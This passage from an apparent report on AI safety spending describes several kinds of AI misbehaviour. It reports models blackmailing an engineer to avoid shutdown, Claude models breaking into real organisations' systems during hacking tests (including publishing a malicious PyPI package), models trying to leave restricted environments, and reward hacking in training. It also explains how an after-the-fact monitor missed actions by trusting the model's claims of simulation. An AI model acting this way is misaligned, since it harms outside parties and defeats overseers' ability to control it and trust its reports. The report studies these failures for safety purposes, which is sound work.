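A useful survey would cover the same organisations in at least two different years and record how much they spent on removing hazards and how much on responding to them. It would also need to record whether spending followed the figures that boards see.

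### What AI companies publish

With AI developers, researchers have looked mainly at published papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. All of them concerned ways to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. The researchers assigned each paper to the category that fitted best:

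| Kind of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers mean) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
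| Model organisms (simple demonstrations of bad behaviour, used to test remedies) | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 0 | 0% |

Safety by design means building systems that are inherently safe, for example with a formal proof that they will behave in certain ways. This and unlearning come closest to structural fixes, and together they account for four papers, or 5%. Training on human feedback also changes the model, and counting it as structural raises the share to 44%. But a model trained this way still has the ability to do harm, and the right prompt may bring it out, so the lower figure seems more accurate. The categories were not designed to separate structural fixes from other work, however.

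Evaluations came fourth, although they produce scores that anyone can compare and would be expected to come first if companies favoured whatever was easiest to measure. Delaney and colleagues' analysis of incentives suggests a different motive. They asked how far each kind of research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it does well on usefulness because it makes a chatbot more likely to answer helpfully. It also reduces the risk of offensive replies that embarrass the company.

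The researchers expected incentives to grow little for three of the neglected areas: safety by design, model organisms and interactions between AI systems. They warned that these might progress slowly without money from governments, universities or philanthropists. They did not assess how promising each area was. Companies may have published little on safety by design because it was unprofitable, or because their scientists doubted that anyone could prove much about a large language model.

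Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. One paper might take two people a month and another fifty people a year, yet each counts once. Companies may keep research private to avoid helping attackers or competitors, or because writing a paper is a chore. Safety test results often appear in the documents that accompany a new model rather than in papers, so the 11% probably understates the work on evaluations. The count is also more than two years old and covers only one period, so it cannot show whether priorities were shifting.

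Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, did look for change over time. They used an AI model to help sort generative AI papers from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 papers as research on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. Company research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Work on problems that appear after release, such as bias, declined.

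Safety made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities', but the exact shares are unclear because the paper's totals don't match. It gives an overall total of 9,439, but its separate totals for companies and universities add up to 8,261. The difference is exactly the number of safety papers, 1,178, so either the larger total counts those papers twice or the smaller one leaves them out. Safety's share is 18% for companies and 13% for universities in the first case, and 15% and 12% in the second.

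The growing attention to testing fits the worry about drift, but the work that Strauss and colleagues found neglected fits it less well. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to have access to records of how AI systems behave in use, so that they can find harm after it begins. This would be a form of response, so the companies were neglecting some kinds of response too.

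Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publicising the harm its products do. That is plausible, but the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Universities may have published little because they lack access to company data. The study searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so it may also have missed papers from both companies and universities.

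The share of a company's publications that are about safety is also a weak measure because it depends on what else the company publishes. A developer that publishes its work on biology and weather, but keeps its methods for improving chatbots secret, will seem to do less safety research than one that publishes only safety research. A developer that starts promoting its products more on its research page will appear to be cutting back on safety, even if its safety team is growing.

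### Counting safety staff

Staff numbers reflect spending more directly than papers do, because salaries are paid every month. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's figures as about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

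As Mentat points out, the figure has no stated definition of safety work. It also leaves out people who do such work part of the time. If one in ten of the other employees spent a fifth of their hours on safety, they would add the equivalent of more than 200 full-time staff and raise the share to about 5%. A headcount also excludes the computing power a safety team uses, which may cost more than the team's salaries.

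A low share might mean that these companies spend too little on safety, but it can't show whether there is drift, which depends on how they divide that spending. For example, a company might have 100 safety staff, 20 of whom work on safer designs. Two years later it has 300, of whom 45 work on design. The design team has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 20% to 15%. Whether this is drift depends on how much harm the 25 new designers could prevent compared with the 175 people who joined the other teams. A rough estimate of this kind exists for levees.

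## AI developers: benchmark reviews, training experiments and incident reports

Healy and Malhotra estimated how much harm disaster preparedness prevents, but nobody has done the same for each kind of safety work at an AI developer. There is better evidence on whether safety metrics track risk. The usual metric is a score on a safety evaluation, a test of a model's harmful abilities or unsafe behaviour. Researchers have reviewed what these tests cover and have trained models to pass one of them to see what else improved. Anthropic has investigated cases in which its models did real damage during testing.

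### What safety benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with known triggers. A typical example is a list of requests that have tricked earlier models into giving forbidden answers. Another 33 search for new versions of a familiar risk, for instance by having software rewrite a harmful request until a model complies. Only two test for failures that nobody had anticipated.

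Testing for known risks is sensible, since the blowdown drum at Texas City was also a known risk. But it is dangerous to treat a good score as evidence about untested risks, and only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out.

Most of the benchmarks (166, or 79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. These rates can count an offensive joke the same as working instructions for a weapon, a flaw they share with TRIR. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those justify their levels with research, industry standards or company policies. About two-thirds (143) test single exchanges, although AI agents now work on one task for many hours. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call the exact counts indicative.

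### From refusal rates to harmful answers

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Yu and colleagues propose combining it with how often people make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots.

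| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. This report follows the appendix, which gives them correctly.

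The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the model gives about 1,000 times as many harmful answers about sexual content as about self-harm. Raising the refusal rate for self-harm by 2.2 points would bring it to 100% and prevent 11 harmful answers per million requests. The same increase for sexual content would prevent about 1,300. Either change would raise the average refusal rate across the four categories by the same amount.

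The developer shouldn't necessarily work on sexual content first, because one answer that helps someone hurt themselves may do more harm than a thousand explicit stories. The calculation also assumes that real users word their requests much like those in the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat may not represent chatbot users in general.

To account for severity, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million requests a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of tests that combined a copyright request with a known trick for getting past a model's restrictions. About 1% of real requests use such tricks, though many of those have nothing to do with copyright. Roughly 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures by the number of requests gives an expected cost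 of about $14,000 a year.

However, the typical award is calculated by averaging logarithms, which gives little weight to the largest awards. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, like the outages in Brooker's example, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the expected cost is about $177,000, but the benchmark score is still 99.4%.

Estimates of total harm can also mislead. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, they estimated the total potential harm from the model in ChatGPT at 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Yet both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases. ChatGPT's total was higher because it has an estimated 20 times as many of these conversations, and its potential harm per conversation was about a third lower. A developer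 choosing between two designs therefore needs the figure per conversation, although a regulator deciding which product to examine first needs the total.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

An older concern is that some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should pursue goals separable from general ability.

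In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and concluded that scores can improve while the properties they are meant to measure remain uncertain. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to rank the models easily. They also cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored better because it is safer or by chance, and the same problem affects injury rates at small construction firms.

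Some newer tests do separate safety from ability. In one Anthropic test this year, the highly capable Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% for the smaller Sonnet 5 and 33% for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1. General ability alone cannot explain these differences.

Better tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a testing company said that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some outside testers said they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. A former researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, said that models are learning to recognise when they are being tested.

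### Training on the test or on advice

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which an AI model works for a fictional company and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. The model also finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They scored each version on the blackmail test and two similar ones, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

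The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training on them. The AI in these examples behaved just as well as before but explained its reasons better, and misbehaviour fell to 3%.

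The researchers also tried conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice. The AI is under no threat and takes no action itself.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour and good reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
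| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two versions have the same score, but they differed on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those they compared. The larger test-like set also contained careful reasoning, so good reasons alone do not seem to explain why the improvement carried over. It probably helped that the advice was so unlike the test.

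The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer in the final step of preparation to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that explains how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

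A similar pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models such as Opus 4.5. The later models also differed in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Both results are a reason for caution about the usual response to a bad score. The blackmail test was useful because it revealed a wider problem. Training on similar scenarios improved the score but left most of that problem in place, so the test could no longer reveal it. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, though they think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as a particular trick that gets past a model's restrictions.

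The audit is also a test, and Anthropic designed both the audit and the training. The experiments mostly used smaller and older models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models a year after the blackmail test: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. The effects of training on advice data may generalise further than those of training on test-like data, without extending to every situation.

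### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests. The tests were exercises in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an error in setting up an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth:

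- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data.
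- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon the task.

At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend). The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their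 task recklessly. If the investigation had ended in July, the main remedy would have been to close the connection.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not predicted any of this. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, the test that Mythos 5 failed in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, a gap well within the margin of error. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

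A model's rank also depends heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than Mythos 5 in that exercise, taking severely harmful actions in 27% of runs. But in a second test, which measured whether models try to leave a restricted computing environment, Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of eight models at 70%, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

### The safer version of Mythos 5

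The September assessment also describes unusually directly how Anthropic chose between safety and something easier to notice. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that taught it to respect limits. Some of these tasks were impossible because of a legitimate barrier, and the model earned a reward only if it gave up without trying to get round it. The second had none of these tasks and also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions.

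The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company had weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy and very little evidence that they helped.

Anthropic now says that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model a broader set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

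This case only partly fits the complaint about safety spending. Anthropic gave up a change to the model itself because the benefit was hard to see, but it did so for usability, not to improve a response metric. A better metric would have helped here, unlike in the multitask example, because its tests did measure the structural change, but too imprecisely to show that it was worth keeping.

### Grading the corrective actions

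Anthropic announced its corrective actions in the September assessment and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, but did not rank them. The grades below are the author's own and follow the VA's action hierarchy. The table omits temporary pauses, outside reviews and security work that was already complete.

| Action | Author's grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
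| Move high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation | Stronger | Limits what a model can reach, whatever it tries |
| Block internet access by default in partners' test environments | Stronger | Removes the route that the models used |
| Build controls that stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | Stronger | Prevents the error if the controls work |
| Use software that detects and blocks escape attempts, then ends the task | Intermediate | Acts without a person but must recognise the attempt |
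| Require partners to monitor tests live and end any that go out of bounds | Intermediate | Partly automatic |
| Require partners to check before testing that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable | Intermediate | A checklist |
| Fix or remove training tasks that reward cheating | Intermediate | Removes a suspected cause, but reviewers must find it |
| Add training tasks that reward a model for stopping | Intermediate | Changes every copy of the model but does not make harm impossible |
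| State the limits of each exercise as instructions to the model | Weaker | Similar to a warning label |
| Extend after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents | Weaker | An alarm that someone must act on |
| Tighten the rules for dismissing warnings about training tasks | Weaker | A policy |
| Test for these behaviours before release | Weaker | Finds the problem but does not fix it |

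Three of the 12 actions (25%) are strong, compared with 0–10% in the hospital audits. Anthropic has only asked partners to commit to the rule for partners, so that rule could count as a policy, which would lower the share to 17%. Both figures come from one person's grading of one company's list, and splitting or combining the actions differently would change them. Still, the list does not seem to be mostly retraining and reminders. Anthropic can rebuild its own computing environments, while a hospital panel in Hong Kong needed several committees to change its records system.

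All three strong actions restrict what a model or an employee can do, but don't change how the model behaves when a restriction fails. The actions aimed at the model's behaviour are intermediate or weaker.

### Could solving visible problems do harm?

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) argues that easily measured safety work can make people less safe, whereas most critics say that it wastes money. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to release a powerful AI system while a legible problem is obviously unsolved, but they may release one despite a problem they don't understand. Solving the legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the other one.

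In a hypothetical example, researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving an obscure problem. If a visible problem delays release for five years, they have a 41% chance of solving the obscure one in time. If extra work solves the visible problem in three years, that chance falls to 27%. Dai concludes that explaining an obscure problem to decision-makers is almost as good as solving it, because they will then delay release.

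The argument depends on leaders delaying release over visible problems, and many of the replies doubt that they do. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If a company will release its system in three years anyway, solving a visible problem makes the system safer without bringing the release forward. Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay release. That narrows it considerably, because much visible safety work may address problems that don't. Another commenter argued that improving the document that sets out how Claude should behave is worthwhile, because Anthropic would not slow down if the document were poor.

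Another argument in the replies is that the best time to work on a problem may be once it is visible, because researchers can then experiment on it. Work on today's models may also be necessary before anyone can solve harder problems, an argument Dai attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. But one commenter worried less about early release than about visible fixes that make obscure problems worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

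Several people asked for examples of obscure problems. Dai at first declined, arguing that readers would dismiss a problem they did not understand, but later published a list. One critic suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. This is a serious difficulty for funders, because an obscure problem and an unimportant one can look the same from outside.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some higher-risk training, then resumed most of this work once it had new safeguards. The visible problem therefore caused a delay, which a visible remedy helped to end. But the slightly worse alignment scores did not stop the release of Mythos 5. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that visible work can do harm more directly, even if it does not speed up any release,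 because training on test-like scenarios can hide a problem that a test had exposed.

### The developers' case

Developers can reply that the structural fixes critics want mostly don't exist yet. Rust's compiler can enforce exact rules about memory, but nobody can write a comparable rule that stops a model from deceiving people and still leaves it useful. Anthropic calls robust alignment of extremely powerful future models "an unsolved technical challenge". If few structural fixes are available, heavy spending on tests and monitoring may be the right choice, and the small share of company papers on inherently safe designs may reflect a shortage of promising ideas.

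Tests also help researchers find fixes. The blackmail test exposed a failure that led Kutasov and colleagues to the advice data, and a separate audit then helped them tell a broad improvement from a narrow one. Another Anthropic experiment tested whether flawed training tasks cause dangerous behaviour. Researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that let it earn rewards by cheating. They then put it in a simplified simulation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did, which suggests that flawed training tasks are a cause developers can remove.

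Removing it has been difficult. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and people had to review every warning. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system for checking them. It found problems with more than 10% of the tasks and brought them back only after fixing them. Both the overload and the remedy fit Repenning and Sterman's account, since Anthropic gave up some production to restore its ability to prevent faults. Reviewers still wrongly dismissed some warnings, and other flawed tasks escaped detection.

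AI may speed up the search for fixes. Anthropic has had AI agents propose and test training changes for ten alignment failures, but it cautions that its tests are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". An agent that tries hundreds of changes against one score will probably find some that improve only the score. Tests that the agents cannot see therefore become more important as the search gets faster.

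The evidence for monitoring is mixed. Anthropic replayed records of the first three incidents through several monitoring systems. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but they block this kind of exercise from the start, so testers cannot use them. A new monitor that blocks escape attempts reliably caught the behaviour. A second new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

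The developers' case is weakest on containment, because engineers already know how to disconnect a computer from the internet. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence. It also monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran, and generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A shortage of scientific ideas does not explain the reliance on one layer or the limited monitoring and review.

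However, isolation is not an option when an agent needs to use the internet. In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Many customers also need agents that can use the internet, so they have to rely on the model's training and on monitoring.

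## Ways AI developers could protect structural work

Claude models broke into real systems partly because nobody had to prove that the test environments were sealed, and probably also because Anthropic had dropped training tasks whose benefit its tests could not show. Structural work like this is easy to postpone when there are other deadlines to meet. A developer could make it harder to postpone by requiring a structural fix after each serious incident, counting the safeguards it has in place, setting resources aside, letting outsiders inspect it, or removing dangerous material before training. Organisations have tried measures similar to each of these, but rarely in a way that shows how much harm they prevented.

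### A strong action after every serious incident

The simplest rule is that a company cannot close an inquiry into a serious incident until it has completed at least one strong action. Staff can still send reminders and run training, but these are no longer enough on their own.

The National Patient Safety Foundation's guide recommends a looser version, with at least one stronger or intermediate action per inquiry. In the Australian audit, 76% of investigations would have passed this version because they proposed at least one medium or strong action, but only 20% would have passed a rule that required a strong one. There is no good test of a compulsory rule of that kind. The nearest evidence is the rise in strong actions at the Virginia hospital system, but that system brought in specialists rather than imposing a quota.

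Anthropic's response to the four break-ins would satisfy the rule, since three of its corrective actions were strong. The incident at Britain's AI Security Institute is a harder case because the testers wanted the model to have internet access, which ruled out sealing the environment. A gateway that let the model reach only approved addresses would count as a strong action, but it would make the test less realistic. The rule therefore needs an exception for cases where every strong action would defeat the purpose of the work. A senior manager could sign the exception and an outside reviewer could read it.

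A company could evade the rule most easily by deciding that an incident was not serious, much as the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied closed most of its inquiries without proposing anything. It could also choose a strong action that does little, since visible involvement by leaders gets the top grade on the VA's scale. Strong actions are also harder to complete than weak ones, so a company could announce a redesign and never finish it.

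Unlike hospitals, AI developers can replay an incident, as Anthropic did to study Mythos 5's reasoning. A developer could also rerun the recorded commands in the repaired environment to see whether they still reach an outside system, and keep the inquiry open until they no longer do. A company couldn't pass this test just by writing a new policy document, though passing wouldn't show that the next model won't find another route.

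### Counting safeguards instead of injuries

A company need not wait for an incident to find out which of its hazards lack a safeguard. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, proposed a way to do this on construction sites and similar workplaces. Hallowell had also led the research on the randomness of injury rates, and the two offered high-energy control assessment (HECA) as an alternative. An observer visits a crew at work, lists the hazards that could kill someone, and calculates

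HECA = high-energy hazards with a direct control / all high-energy hazards.

A hazard is high-energy if it carries more than 1,500 joules, above which contact with a person will most likely cause serious injury or death. A hanging load's energy is its mass times gravity times its height, so a 50 kg load exceeds the threshold at just over three metres. Observers seldom need to calculate this, because a set of 13 icons covers about 85% of the high-energy hazards that researchers have recorded as main causes of serious injuries and deaths.

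A direct control must meet three conditions:

1. It is aimed at that particular hazard.
2. When someone has installed, verified and used it properly, it removes the energy or reduces a person's exposure to less than 1,500 joules.
3. It still works if a worker makes a mistake during the job.

Signs, training and alertness do not meet the third condition. The definition is therefore close to that of a structural fix, although it also covers some protective equipment, such as a properly anchored fall-arrest harness.

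In the paper's example, a crew uses lifting machinery to place a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls. For instance, engineered supports hold up the pipe, and the nearby power line is switched off. Only the workers' care protects them from the other four, which are the hanging load, its swing, the moving machine and passing traffic. HECA is therefore 5/9, or 56%. The observer thought a hard physical barricade was the only feasible direct control for those four. Barricades that controlled all four would raise the score to 100%, while retraining the entire crew instead would leave it at 56%.

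One visit reveals little about a company, since the 95% interval for five out of nine runs from 21% to 86%. But hazards are far more common than injuries, and Oguz Erkal and Hallowell point out that a company making 100 safety observations a month could collect more than 1,000 assessments a year. With 1,000 independent assessments, a score of 56% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The true margin is wider, because hazards on one site often share a safeguard, as the barricades show. Even so, a year of HECA could give useful information to a firm too small to learn anything from its injuries over the same period.

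Oguz Erkal and Hallowell wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet tested whether HECA predicts future harm, so a higher score may not mean fewer deaths. HECA gives every high-energy hazard equal weight, and early scores depend on the observer's judgement. It is also easy to manipulate. If the observer in the example had left out two of the uncontrolled hazards, the score would have been 5/7, or 71%. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell warn that people will be tempted to manipulate any metric once they are rewarded for it, and they recommend using HECA for learning rather than for comparing companies.

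### A safeguard count for AI

A developer could list the ways a model might do severe harm and count how many have a direct control. It would have to judge severity without a simple numerical threshold like 1,500 joules. The third condition would also need to be stricter. A model, unlike a hanging load, may look for a way around a control, so the control has to work even if staff make mistakes and the model tries to defeat it.

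The entries below are invented:

| Severe hazard | Safeguard | Direct control? |
|---|---|---|
| A model in a hacking exercise reaches the internet from the company's machines | The machines have no outside connection, and an automatic probe confirms this before each run | Yes |
| A model does the same from a partner's machines | The partner fills in a checklist | No |
| An agent deletes customers' data | The agent's account cannot delete anything | Yes |
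| An agent switches off its own monitoring | Its instructions forbid this | No |
| An intruder copies the model | The servers cap the amount of data that can leave, and regular tests confirm the cap | Yes |

The developer scores 3/5, or 60%. Clearer instructions and faster alert handling don't change the score, but moving the partner's exercises to the company's sealed machines raises it to 80%.

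The developer should weight its count of sealed test environments by how many runs take place in each. If it has sealed 190 of its 200 environments but 40% of runs take place in the other ten, it could report that 95% of environments are protected when only 60% of runs are. Even protecting 99% of runs might not be enough, because 1% of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed after the break-ins would be about 1,400.

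Safeguards also have to be running, and a company can be wrong about whether its own are. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of its own risks, describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed, in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. If staff had filled in a list of safeguards from memory during those months, they would presumably have ticked that one. Anthropic might have found the gap within days if it had sent a harmless test request that should trigger the filter through each customer route to the model every day.

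A classifier would not count as a direct control under a strict reading, because it has to recognise each dangerous request. Current methods of training a model to be honest would not count either. Some of the most serious hazards would therefore stay on the list as uncontrolled for years, which a developer's public relations staff may dislike. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell accept such gaps in construction, where they treat hazards without a feasible direct control as opportunities for research.

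### Reserving computing power and time

A list of missing safeguards is of little use if nobody has time to build them. The engineers Repenning and Sterman studied worked around a new process because their project deadlines stayed the same. A company can try to prevent this by setting resources aside before the next deadline.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then, to be used over four years. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly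 turned down its requests for computing power.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of a fixed amount of computing power while OpenAI was growing fast. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, that 20% would be 1.25% of the total after four years.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was reserving time for alignment and security work by delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei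 wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader who replied to the post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will hardly slow dangerous AI. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, their model puts the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. Pretraining has stopped but other research has not, so most of the six weeks is not lost. They expect more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research:

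| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the waiting period applies throughout the years of fastest progress.

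The forecast does not measure how much structural work the delay protects. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the gain could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The delay also puts the work in the right order, since a company can't properly protect a model that someone has already copied. Its value depends mostly on what happens in January if the work is unfinished. The delay would be a real barrier if security and alignment had to pass a published test before training starts. If training starts on schedule whatever the result, staff will have gained only six weeks.

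Delaying a training run is harder to fake than devoting a share of computing power to safety. A company can reach a 20% share by relabelling work, for example by counting all training on human feedback as safety work, but it cannot easily hide from its own employees that a training run has begun.

Either kind of promise can disappear when competition intensifies. In an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, pointed out that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos. The record partly supports both men. Anthropic loosened a written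 promise to slow down and later slowed down voluntarily, which is encouraging about its present leaders but does not give outsiders a commitment they can hold future leaders to.

### Assessors inside the company

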